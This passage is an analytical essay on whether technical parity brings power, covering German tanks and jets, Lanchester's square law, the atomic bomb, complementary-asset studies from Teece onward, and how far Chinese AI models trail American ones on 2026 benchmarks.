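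Harrison explains that until late 1941 or 1942, Germany and Japan used surprise, speed and skill to defeat an economically stronger group of countries. They hoped to win before their opponents could mobilise. When they failed, the Allies had time to build more weapons and replace their losses, and economic size began to matter more than military skill.

### Four tanks

In 1941 German troops invading the Soviet Union met tanks better than their own. German designers responded with the heavy Tiger and the somewhat lighter Panther. The table compares these with the main Soviet and American tanks, using Harrison's specifications and rounded production totals.

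| | Weight | Main gun | Range | Number built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger I | 55 tons | 88 mm | 100 km | 1,350 |
| Panther | 45 tons | 75 mm | 177 km | 6,000 |
| T-34 (Soviet) | 31 tons | 76 mm | 300 km | over 55,000 |
| Sherman (American) | 34 tons | 75 mm | 180 km | 49,000 |

The Panther and the Sherman had guns of the same calibre, but the Panther's shell left the barrel about 50% faster, so it could pierce thicker armour. Later versions of the T-34 and Sherman had more powerful guns, which narrowed the gap.

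The German army rushed about 200 Panthers to the battle of Kursk in July 1943. Five days into the fighting, only about ten were fit for action. Soviet guns and mines had disabled many, and others had broken down. The T-34 had mechanical problems too. One that the US Army tested in 1942 ran only 343 km before dust got through its poor air filter and ruined the engine. But Soviet factories could replace a lost T-34 far more easily than German factories could replace a Panther.

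A Tiger could travel only a third as far as a T-34 before refuelling, and Germany had much less fuel than its opponents. *Did Economics Cause World War II?* (Gordon, 2008) reports that in 1942 Britain imported more than five times as much oil from the United States as Germany did from Romania. The Soviet army also received about 400,000 American trucks, while much of the German army still relied on horses to move its supplies.

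### Lanchester's square law

In 1914, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out how far quality can make up for numbers. He imagined two forces whose members can all fire at one another. Side A has *A* units, each destroying *a* enemy units an hour, and side B has *B* units, each destroying *b*. Side B therefore loses *aA* units an hour, and side A loses *bB*.

Dividing one loss rate by the other and adding up the losses over the battle shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant as both sides shrink. If this difference is positive, A still has units left when B has none. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units that the enemy must destroy.

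Suppose Red has 300 tanks of quality 1 and Blue has 100 tanks. A side's strength is its quality times the square of its number of tanks, so Red's strength is 90,000 and Blue's is 10,000 times its quality. Blue therefore needs tanks nine times as effective just to draw. The table shows what happens if both sides fight to the finish.

| Blue's quality compared with Red's | Winner | Winner's tanks left |
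|---|---|---|
| Equal | Red | 283 |
| 3 times as good | Red | 245 |
| 6 times as good | Red | 173 |
| 9 times as good | Neither | 0 |

Blue does much better if it can fight Red's tanks in three separate groups of 100. Each group has a strength of only 10,000, for a total of 30,000, so Blue can draw if its tanks are three times as effective as Red's. This partly explains Germany's early victories, since it fought several of its opponents one after another.

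Breakdowns, fuel shortages and a lack of crews reduce the number of tanks an army can use, and under the square law its strength is proportional to the square of that number. An army that can field only half its tanks has a quarter of the strength it would have with all of them. If a different design is twice as good but half as likely to be running, an army with the same number of tanks has half the strength.

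In 1944 Allied factories made almost exactly three tanks for every German one. Under Lanchester's square law, a side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective. This doesn't mean that a German tank had to be nine times as good, because the law assumes that every unit can find a target, most tanks fought infantry, artillery and anti-tank guns as well as other tanks, and the defender could often fire first from cover. Lanchester had a separate rule for fighting in which each unit can engage only one enemy at a time, as in hand-to-hand combat. Under that rule, strength is quality times the number of units, so the outnumbered side needs units only three times as effective.

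The square law fits real battles poorly. In 1954 the American analyst J. H. Engel used Lanchester's equations to closely reproduce the daily number of American troops on Iwo Jima, but he had estimated the loss rates from the same battle and had no daily count of Japanese troops to check the results for their side. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes had daily data for both sides at Kursk and in the Ardennes, and reported in 2004 that neither the square law nor Lanchester's other simple rules fitted either battle particularly well. Terrain, surprise and the decision to attack or retreat can change losses more than numbers do. The law explains why an outnumbered force can lose so heavily, but it is a weak basis for forecasts about tanks or anything else that comes in large numbers, such as copies of an AI model.

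### The jet fighter

Germany's Messerschmitt 262 was the first jet fighter to enter service. It was 190 km/h faster than the Mustang, the main American escort fighter, according to the National Air and Space Museum's *Messerschmitt Me 262 A-1a Schwalbe (Swallow)*. Germany built 1,443 of the jets, only about 300 of which saw combat, while the United States built more than 15,000 Mustangs.

The Messerschmitt 262's first problem was its engines. As Price explains in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, the Allied blockade had left Germany short of nickel and chromium, which steel needs to withstand great heat, so the turbine blades slowly stretched and the combustion chambers buckled. The early engines rarely ran for more than ten hours, and the version that went into mass production had a nominal life of 25 hours. In September 1944, more than a hundred finished airframes had no engines.

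By January 1945 Germany had plenty of jets but too few trained pilots. The air force had received more than 500 jets, but only about 60 were in operational units, none of them as daytime fighters. Bad weather and American raids kept interrupting flight training. One pilot recalled that his classroom instruction on the new aircraft lasted a single afternoon. The air force also retrained bomber pilots, who already knew how to fly on instruments, but gave them little practice in air combat.

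Allied pilots soon learned to wait near the airfields and attack the jets during take-off or landing, when they were slow. In its first full month of operations, the first jet fighter unit claimed 19 Allied aircraft and lost 13 of its own, seven of them to accidents or technical failures.

On 10 April 1945, about 60 jets fought more than 1,000 Allied bombers and fighters. *Goering's Big Bungle* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2008) reports that the jets shot down 27 aircraft and lost 31 of their own. Each jet therefore destroyed about 0.45 aircraft and each Allied aircraft about 0.03, which by this crude measure made a jet about 15 times as effective. Under the square law, a jet would have had to be nearly 280 times as effective for an even fight. The true requirement was probably much lower, because not all the Allied aircraft would have met a jet and many were bombers.

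Price calculates that Hitler's order in May 1944 to use the jet first as a bomber delayed the first fighter unit by less than three weeks, because the engine was not ready for mass production anyway. Hitler is popularly blamed for the jet's late arrival, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the fault lies with Hermann Goering, the head of the air force. He stopped work on jet engines in February 1940 because he expected the war to be over by 1941, and only about 35 engineers remained on the programme. The magazine suggests that jets might have fought in 1943 without Goering's order. But an earlier jet would still have needed scarce alloys, for which the submarine programme had a higher priority.

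### Why Germany made less

Historians disagree about whether Germany could have done much better. Overy (2020), in *The German economy from peace to war*, blames poor organisation. Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium, machine tools and workers than Britain, yet from 1939 to 1942 Britain made more of almost every major kind of weapon. The German armed forces were slow to accept mass production. The army preferred specialist firms and demanding specifications, and requests from the front led to constant changes in the factories.

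In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze (2006) puts more weight on Germany's shortage of resources. In 1941 the combined economies of Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were more than four times the size of Germany's. Germany could not close the gap by conquest. In 1943 seven occupied territories supplied only 9.3% of its armaments. By the end of 1941, according to Gordon, Britain had received 5,000 aircraft from the United States, while Germany had obtained 78 from France and the Netherlands.

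Tooze and Overy also disagree about Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in 1942 and took credit for an "armaments miracle". Tooze thinks nothing Speer did changed Germany's basic predicament. Scherner and Streb's *The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (2016) recalculates output and productivity, finds no break in 1942, and attributes the apparent miracle to manipulated statistics. Overy replies that steady productivity gains do not rule out waste, because Germany still produced very little for the resources it had.

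The Soviet Union's record in 1942 supports Overy. Germany and the Soviet Union were each devoting a little over 60% of their national income to the war. The Soviet economy was much smaller, but it produced nearly twice as many combat aircraft and four times as many tanks as Germany's. Even so, better organisation would probably not have saved Germany. If it had made twice as many tanks and aircraft from 1942 to 1944, the three Allies would still have outproduced it by more than two to one in each.

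### Weapons that never reached a battle

Phillips O'Brien, a historian of strategy, argues that tanks have received too much attention. In a column for VoxEU, he calculates that they made up 5% to 10% of German munitions output, usually closer to 5%, while aircraft made up half or more. He puts German tank losses at Kursk at about 0.2% of a year's output, which must mean output of all munitions, since 0.2% of the tanks built in 1943 would be only about 20.

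O'Brien argues that Allied ships and aircraft destroyed most German and Japanese strength before it reached a battlefield. Bombing and blockade kept raw materials from the factories, so many weapons were never built. Raids on the factories destroyed others. More were lost on the way to the front, partly because fuel shortages had cut pilot training. At times Japan lost twice as many aircraft outside combat as in it.

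German fighter production supports this part of his argument. According to Tooze, monthly aircraft output rose from 1,323 in February 1944 to 3,538 in September. But in the first five months of that year, as many fighter pilots were killed or disabled as the air force had at the start. On 6 June, when the Allies landed in Normandy, Allied aircraft in the west flew 14,000 sorties and German aircraft flew 275, a ratio of about 50 to one, though the Allies made fewer than four combat aircraft for every German one that year. Germany had also spread its air force over several fronts, so a lack of pilots and fuel explains only part of the difference between the two ratios.

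*World War II* (Harrison 2015), a review of O'Brien's book, largely accepts these findings. Harrison adds comparable figures for the Soviet Union, where aircraft and ships took about a third of munitions spending in 1944, compared with about two-thirds in Germany and Britain and nearly three-quarters in the United States. But he thinks O'Brien undervalues soldiers and territory. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad as well as 2,000 tanks, and the Allies could not finally disarm it until their infantry occupied the country. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, the air and sea war would have become much harder. Harrison concludes that no single theatre decided the war.

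O'Brien's evidence weakens the case for using production figures to measure military strength. A fighter counts toward a country's output even if the air force can't use it for lack of fuel or a trained pilot. In Teece's terms, fuel and trained pilots are complementary assets. The Allies had more of these as well as more weapons, so counting only the weapons produced understates their advantage.

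### From fission to the bomb

As Harrison points out, the atomic bomb project was not guaranteed to succeed, so until it did, the Allies had to rely on quantity of weapons.

The science behind the bomb began in Berlin in December 1938, when the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Their former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split. This process, called fission, releases energy and neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Scientists published these findings in 1939, and by the middle of the war Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan had begun fission research with military uses in mind.

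The hard part was obtaining the explosive. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a weight difference of about 1%. The alternative was plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces from ordinary uranium. Workers had to extract it from intensely radioactive material by remote control.

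The American effort, known as the Manhattan Project, cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, and perhaps half a million in total because turnover was high. About 63% of the money went to the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 21% to the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only about 4%.

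The Manhattan Project drew on complementary assets the United States already had. The chemical company DuPont designed and built Hanford, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak ran plants at Oak Ridge. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Treasury lent more than 13,000 tonnes of silver to use instead. Because nobody knew which method of producing fissile material would work, the government paid for several at once.

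Britain had the knowledge to make an atomic bomb but lacked the spare industrial capacity to build the necessary plants during the war. Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, explained in 1940 how a uranium bomb small enough for an aircraft could work, and a British committee confirmed in 1941 that it was feasible. From 1943 most of the leading British scientists in the field joined the American project, and Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952.

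### The German decision of 1942

The German army took control of fission research in 1939. Early in 1942 its weapons office concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and handed most of the work back to civilian scientists. In June the physicist Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Speer, who understood from them that a bomb would take years. Speer later recalled that they asked for surprisingly little money. The government kept funding reactor research but did not attempt an industrial programme. The German effort cost several million marks and employed perhaps a hundred scientists at any one time.

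In mid-1942 German and American reactor experiments were roughly level. Heisenberg's group in Leipzig had built a small assembly that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, and Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago obtained a comparable result at about the same time. That December Fermi's group achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and the Germans never achieved one. American industry supplied tonnes of very pure graphite and uranium for Fermi's experiment, so the country's complementary assets helped it get ahead of Germany in science as well as production.

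Germany had other handicaps. The Nazi government had driven out many of the country's best physicists. In 1941 a mistaken measurement suggested that graphite would not work in a reactor, so the Germans depended on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers later attacked. Historians still argue about how well Heisenberg understood the bomb and how much he wanted to build it.

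Cost only partly explains the decision. On Goldsmith's estimates, Germany produced $39 billion worth of munitions from 1942 to 1944. A project as expensive as the American one would have cost about 5% of that, compared with 2% of munitions production in the United States. Germany spent roughly 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, which did far less military damage than an atomic bomb could have. But the nuclear plants would also have needed electricity, chemical engineers and safety from bombing, all of which Germany increasingly lacked. Given what German officials expected in 1942, their decision was reasonable. The Americans did not have a bomb until July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

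### One aircraft in place of 220

The United States tested a plutonium bomb on 16 July 1945, then destroyed much of Hiroshima on 6 August and much of Nagasaki on 9 August. The official US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that it would have taken 220 B-29 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs to do what a single aircraft did at Hiroshima.

The United States could destroy cities before it had atomic bombs. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 B-29s burned much of Tokyo and killed perhaps 100,000 people. The atomic bomb greatly reduced the number of aircraft and crews needed for such a raid, and once Oak Ridge and Hanford were running, each further bomb added little to the total cost.

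A country with an atomic bomb would also have had great difficulty using it without an aircraft like the B-29, which could carry more than four tonnes over very long distances. The B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, more than the bomb programme.

### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb is often compared to a decisive lead in AI. It lasted just over four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, had suggested that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date was mid-1953.

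Groves had counted partly on the Soviet Union having very little high-grade uranium ore. During the war the United States and Britain had set out to buy up the world's supply, much of it from the Belgian Congo. But the Soviet army captured about 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in Germany, and the Soviet government opened mines in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Poorer ore cost more to process, but the expense mattered less because the state put the bomb ahead of almost everything else.

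Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It still had to build its own reactor and plutonium separation plant, using large numbers of prisoners. The Soviet Union later copied IBM's computers with much less success. A few bombs were enough to end the American nuclear monopoly, but an economy needed thousands of reliable computers.

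For most of its four-year atomic monopoly, the United States had few bombs. Declassified figures put the stockpile at 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. In 1948 the bombs were still stored in parts, a team of about 40 needed two days to assemble one, and only about 30 bombers could carry them. The stockpile reached about 170 in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

The monopoly brought little visible political gain. Japan surrendered within days of the bombings, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it, and historians dispute which mattered more. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control that would have let the United States keep its bombs until the system was working. Communist governments took over most of Eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. President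 Truman sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but these were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted until May 1949, and the city held out because American and British transports flew in food and coal.

American leaders had good reasons not to press their advantage. They doubted that a few dozen bombs could defeat the Soviet Union, whose army might have overrun Western Europe in response. A threat to destroy cities over a disputed election or a blocked road was also hard to justify or make credible, and Stalin behaved as though he did not expect one.

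The bomb may have achieved more as a deterrent. It allowed the United States to cut its armed forces from about 12 million to about 1.5 million within two years without leaving Western Europe defenceless, and may have prevented a Soviet attack. Nobody can measure this deterrent effect, because there is no firm evidence that Stalin intended to attack.

After the Soviet test, both countries knew how to make atomic bombs, but in 1950 the United States had about 300 and the Soviet Union about five.

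## What the historical cases have in common and whether they are a fair sample

In most of the five historical cases, a good design did little for a company or country that lacked the means to use it. The table compares the cases. Ordinary weapons and the atomic bomb have separate rows because an army needed thousands of tanks but only a few bombs.

| Case | Technical parity? | Missing complement | Could the loser get it in time? | Who gained, and what |
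|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMI's scanner | Briefly, in 1979, after EMI had lost an early lead | Hospital customers and money | Partly. EMI hired a sales force but ran out of money | GE gained the market |
| Xerox's personal computer | No. Xerox was ahead in 1973, but its Star was slow and closed | Cheap sales channels and outside software | Yes, but Xerox did not try hard | Apple, 3Com and Adobe gained markets and profit |
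| IBM PC | Yes, from about 1983 | Control of the operating system and processor | Perhaps in 1981, but not by 1987 | Microsoft and Intel gained profit and control, and buyers got cheaper computers |
| Soviet computers | Roughly, in the early 1950s only | Component factories, printers, repair staff and software | No | The United States gained economic strength and some military advantage |
| German tanks and jets | No. The best German designs were ahead from 1943 | Factory output, fuel and pilots | No | The Allies won the war |
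| Atomic bomb | Not until 1949 | Uranium plants and reactors | The Soviet Union needed four years | The United States gained a monopoly but little visible political power |

Only the PC makers had technical parity for long. Xerox, Germany and the United States in 1945 were ahead of their rivals, so those cases are evidence about technical leads. They still bear on parity, because if a lead achieves little without complementary assets, an equal design should achieve even less. Soviet computers were behind American ones in nearly every respect, so they are weak evidence about parity.

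### When equal technology brought unequal power

Four conditions recur in the cases where good technology failed to bring equal power:

1. Rivals could copy the technology or match it with designs of their own. Most of EMI's competitors ignored its patents, and any manufacturer could buy a substitute for IBM's BIOS.
2. The technology's value depended on quantity. One excellent computer or tank did little for an economy or an army.
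3. A complement was scarce and slow to build. Germany could not train jet pilots in a few weeks, and the Soviet Union could not quickly learn to mass-produce integrated circuits.
4. Nobody who had the complement would share it on acceptable terms. Western governments refused to sell chip-making equipment to the Soviet Union, and no country at war can rent its enemy's factories.

The scarcity of a complement and the lack of a willing partner matter most. If other companies will supply the complement, a firm can usually get as much as it needs, as Dell, 3Com and Adobe did.

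A complement can also become scarcer while an industry is growing. Mitchell's case study of EMI describes how several early scanner makers soon left the business, leaving some hospitals with expensive machines that worked poorly and that nobody could fix. By the end of 1977 buyers were warier of newcomers. Five established suppliers still had about 70% of the American market for other imaging equipment. A newcomer could hire sales staff within a year, but it could not quickly prove that it would still be there to repair a scanner in ten years.

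Large complementary assets were less useful when they suited an older product, as Xerox's copier sales force did. They also lost value when substitutes became common, as IBM's name did once other companies' machines ran the same programs. Mass production mattered less when a few units were enough, as with the atomic bomb.

### Why people remember these cases

Foss (2007), in *Why the Strong May Be Late*, calls the CT scanner one of the favourite cases in technology strategy classes. It is memorable because an outsider invented something important and lost the market to a giant. An outsider that succeeded would illustrate Teece's theory less well, and few people would study one that failed with a dull product.

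Choosing only cases that fit a theory can make a worthless theory look good. Suppose 200 firms each introduce a good invention. Half have a sales force, half do not, and 60 firms in each half fail. The sales forces made no difference, but an author looking for firms that failed without one will find 60 examples. To test the theory, the author also needs the 40 firms that succeeded without a sales force and the 60 that failed with one. Xerox and DEC are useful cases because they failed in personal computers despite having large complementary assets.

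The five cases are all upsets, so they also leave out rivals with equal technology that stayed roughly equal. Boeing and Airbus, for example, have divided the market for large airliners since the 1990s. Both have factories, capital and worldwide maintenance networks, so their rough parity fits the theory.

Later accounts also leave out facts that complicate the cases. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* (Rothaermel and Hill, 2005) says that EMI lost to GE because it lacked specialised complementary assets, but does not mention that GE's scanner was also faster when EMI permanently lost its lead.

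The cases are not a fair sample, so they cannot show how often a lack of complements hurts an innovator, though they can suggest how it does.

### Studies of whole industries

One remedy is to follow an industry through a change of technology and include the firms that did well. *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997) does this for makers of typesetting machines, which prepare text for printing, from 1886 to 1990. It combines statistics with interviews.

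Typesetting went through three radical changes in that time. Managers and engineers told Tripsas that established firms had invested at least as much in each new technology as newcomers had. Wu, Wan and Levinthal (2014) point out in *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* that the established firms' machines were still worse. Large font libraries, which other companies found hard to replicate, protected these firms. Tripsas explained in Convergence's interview *How Firms Adapt To Technology* that the fonts gave them time to adapt. When Adobe needed high-quality typefaces for desktop publishing, it licensed them from one of these firms, Mergenthaler Linotype, whose fonts dated back to the 1800s.

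Typesetting is better evidence for Teece than EMI is, because the firms with the complementary assets survived even with inferior machines. But fonts are an unusual asset because they don't wear out and a typeface designed for one kind of machine is still valuable on the next.

Will Mitchell studied medical imaging as a whole, not just EMI. In work from 1989 that Rothaermel and Hill summarise, he found that established imaging companies with more specialised complementary assets were more likely to enter a new branch of the field, and entered it sooner. In *Dual clocks* (1991), he asked whether early entrants did better, and measured each company's order of entry both among all entrants and among established companies only.

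GE was the first of the leading X-ray companies to make a strong move into CT scanners, although at least seven other companies had sold them before GE introduced its own design. A study that used only the order of all entrants might count GE as late and conclude from its success that being late is an advantage. Mitchell found that the timing of entry involved a trade-off between market share and survival. He also warned that errors are especially likely in a study with survivor bias, which leaves out the companies that failed. A sample of only famous failures has the opposite bias.

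Rothaermel and Hill compared four industries from 1972 to 1997. In each one, a new technology made much of the established firms' research and production knowledge obsolete. They classified the complementary assets each technology needed as generic or specialised, counting cospecialised assets as specialised. They plotted the established firms' return on equity and return on assets and looked for the date when the trend changed most clearly, allowing for economic growth, seasonal changes and how concentrated the industry was.

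| Industry and new technology | Complements needed | Established firms' returns | Alliances a year after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers: the PC | Generic: shops and resellers | Worsened from 1983 | 5 |
| Steel: the electric arc furnace | Generic: independent steel dealers | Worsened from 1981 | 6 |
| Drugs: biotechnology | Specialised: regulatory expertise and sales forces | Improved from 1985–86 | 78 |
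| Telephones: mobile networks | Specialised: switching networks | Improved from 1985–88 | 53 |

In steel, newcomers melted scrap in small mills that cost about a tenth as much per ton of capacity as traditional mills. They sold through existing dealers and so did not need the old companies. Small mills supplied none of America's steel in 1970 and half of it by 2000.

Biotechnology companies were in a weaker position because they had neither the money nor the sales staff to bring a drug to market. Getting a drug through trials could cost more than $500 million and take up to 15 years. At the end of the study period, established companies marketed seven of the ten best-selling biotechnology drugs, although they had developed none of them. Those seven drugs brought in more than $5 billion a year, and the established companies kept about half.

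Rothaermel and Hill also compared individual firms. Cash helped an established firm more where complements were generic, perhaps because the firm had little to offer a newcomer except a buyout. Research spending helped more where complements were specialised, since a firm that understood the new technology made a better partner. The research finding held for both measures of profit, but the cash finding was clear only for return on equity.

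The study correctly predicted the direction of change in all four industries, but four is a small sample. If returns were equally likely to rise or fall, someone guessing at random would get all four right one time in 16. There are also other explanations, since the 1984 break-up of AT&T's telephone monopoly came just before the change in that industry, and drug companies were also doing well with conventional medicines.

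Classifying the assets is also difficult. Rothaermel and Hill treat the PC's complements as generic, whereas Teece had counted IBM's name as a cospecialised asset. Rothaermel and Hill already knew how the industry had developed. They reply that people can make such judgements once a technology exists, and that in 1973 someone might have predicted that biotechnology would change how companies discovered drugs but not how they sold them. That is plausible, although many biotechnology companies at the time tried to become complete drug companies and failed.

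### When complements failed to protect their owners

Established firms did well in these studies when the new technology still needed their fonts, sales staff or networks, and badly when newcomers could reach customers some other way. Complementary assets can also lead a firm to choose the wrong technology.

In 1953 NCR, which made mechanical cash registers, bought one of the first computer companies. The acquired company's engineers had a machine that used binary arithmetic, but a senior engineer recalled that talk of binary "scared our salesmen". Under pressure from NCR headquarters, they designed a decimal version for business customers. Kodak built the first digital camera in 1975, then put much of its early effort into products that kept film in use, such as a system for storing scanned negatives on a compact disc. It filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012.

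Wu and colleagues argue that such choices can be rational. In their mathematical model, an established firm chooses between a more promising technology that makes its complements less valuable and a less promising one that uses them. To illustrate with invented numbers, the better technology might be worth $100 million to any firm that develops it, and the other $70 million, plus $50 million to a firm that already has the right factories and shops. The established firm chooses the inferior technology because it expects $120 million, while a newcomer without those assets chooses the better one. If more customers then switch to the better technology than the established firm expected, its factories and shops lose their value too.

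Tripsas puts more of the blame on managers' beliefs. By 1989 Polaroid was spending 42% of its research budget on digital imaging. But its managers believed the company made money by selling film, just as razor makers profit from blades, and they would not release a digital camera until it could produce an instant print. A film business could make this belief profitable for decades, so it is hard to separate the two explanations in Polaroid's case.

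Fear of undercutting existing products can also delay a firm that has other advantages. The economist Igami modeled competition among makers of hard disk drives using data from 1981 to 1998. Established makers introduced new drives later than newcomers despite a substantial cost advantage, and fear of undercutting their existing products explained at least 51% of the difference in timing. Cozzolino and Rothaermel (2018) conclude that when a new technology replaces complements such as manufacturing and distribution, established firms do best to cooperate with one another against the newcomers.

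### Technologies with many uses

*Profiting from Enabling Technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) extends Teece's single-product theory to technologies with uses in many industries, such as lasers and some AI algorithms. Teece, one of the paper's four authors, had already argued that the pioneers of such technologies capture little of the value, and the paper gives several reasons why.

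An inventor cannot foresee every use when filing a patent, so the patent may not cover some of them, and infringement is hard to monitor across dozens of industries. Each industry also needs its own complementary assets, and few companies can afford even one set. A general design usually suits a particular job less well than a specialised one. But an inventor with many possible customers can make them compete with one another to get better terms.

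Suppose a laser made for skin clinics is worth $100 million a year to them, and its inventor keeps half, or $50 million. A general-purpose laser is worth only $60 million a year to the clinics, but also $60 million to each of nine other industries. Its inventor keeps half the value in the clinics, which it knows well, and a tenth in the other industries, for a total of $84 million. That is more than the first inventor earns, but only 14% of the $600 million the general-purpose laser is worth.

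Echelon, a Californian company, did much worse. In 1990 it launched a networking technology for automatic controls in buildings, factories, transport and homes. Tens of millions of devices came to use it, but Echelon lacked the complements it needed across so many industries. Another firm bought the company for $45 million in 2018.

Gambardella and colleagues also analysed 7,290 patented inventions from a survey of European inventors. For inventions with narrow uses, stronger legal protection was associated with more licensing and less production by the inventor's own firm. Where the firm lacked complements, a typical increase in protection was associated with a change of about two percentage points in the probability of each. The pattern was unclear for inventions with many uses. Where protection was weak, firms with complements were 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to use the invention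 in their own products, whether it had narrow uses or many. These are correlations, and the researchers do not regard them as a full test of the theory.

When a technology has many uses, one company is unlikely to own all the complementary assets, so the gains should spread across industries. An asset that every use required would be an exception, because its owner could bargain with all those industries at once.

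### Military power

Profit does not measure a weapon's worth to an army, which may have to reorganise to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposes adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. The financial burden is heavier when the equipment is expensive and has no civilian market. Change is harder for an organisation that experiments little, defines its main task narrowly or has had many years to form habits.

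When an innovation is expensive but fits existing forces, rich countries should gain most. When it is cheap but disruptive, newer organisations have the advantage. If it is both expensive and disruptive, few will adopt it and the leaders should stay ahead for longer. Horowitz's cases include aircraft carriers, which Britain pioneered at the end of the First World War. The Royal Navy saw carriers mainly as support for battleships, and the air force controlled their aircraft for most of the interwar period. By 1941 the Japanese and American navies had overtaken the Royal Navy. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little. The Provisional IRA had the money and skill to adopt it but never did, while several newer groups did.

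Money and factories are complementary assets in Teece's sense, but a willingness to reorganise is harder to buy. Including that willingness in the analysis helps to explain why the side with more assets sometimes loses. But it also brings back the problem of hindsight, since a navy's resistance to change is easiest to see after a defeat. Horowitz tried to reduce this problem by using signs that an observer could check beforehand, such as an organisation's age.

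In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli question whether rivals can copy modern weapons at all. They argue that weapons have become so complex that designs and stolen data are no longer enough, because much of the necessary knowledge lies in the experience of large teams. Germany, they note, had battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* in service within three years of that ship's completion in 1906. China spent heavily and used cyber-espionage, but they judge that its J-20 stealth fighter still fell well short of the American F-22.

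The two imitators differed in their starting points as well as in the complexity of what they copied. Germany was already a leading industrial power in 1906, while China had started much further behind. China's gap later narrowed, and by 2021 it was displaying J-20s with its own engines in place of Russian ones. Germany matched the British battleship design, but Britain still had more of these ships when war began in 1914.

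*The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) similarly argues that drones require too much industrial skill and support to spread easily. This is still true of large, long-range drones. But by 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million small ones a year, largely from commercial parts. Horowitz's theory fits these better, because a civilian market had already made the parts cheap. Russia and Ukraine could both build the drones, and each has had to compete for trained operators, radio links that resist jamming and a steady supply of components, many of them from China.

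## Chinese AI developers with strong models and little computing capacity

Chinese AI developers have built models close to the best American ones while owning a small fraction of the world's AI chips. Chips meet two of the conditions from the historical cases, because they are slow to make and the American government restricts their sale to China.

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released its R1 model. American technology companies temporarily lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, as some investors concluded that good models might not need so much expensive hardware. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Both companies have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters they publish so that anyone with enough hardware can run them.

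### How far behind the models are

In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7%, and Stanford HAI concluded that the gap "has effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a website that rates models by votes, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the Chinese model Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464.

A percentage gap means little on such a scale because the scale's starting point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any change in the models. The 39-point gap means voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can raise their ratings by testing several variants or by training on similar votes.

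The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, found a larger gap. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a method from school examinations to combine the results, estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, as an examiner would for students and questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is one half when θ and δ are equal.

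CAISI rated the models' abilities on a scale where every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12 times as high. GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

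The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (public) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (public) | 90% | 96% |
| Abstract puzzles (mostly secret) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (secret) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking exercises | 32% | 71% |

On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months old. CAISI is not a neutral party, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions. DeepSeek's model may have done better on public tests because similar questions were in its training data. Or those tests may have become too easy to separate good models, since no model can score much above 97%.

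The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose parameters are private, by an average of four months. In a separate comparison, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

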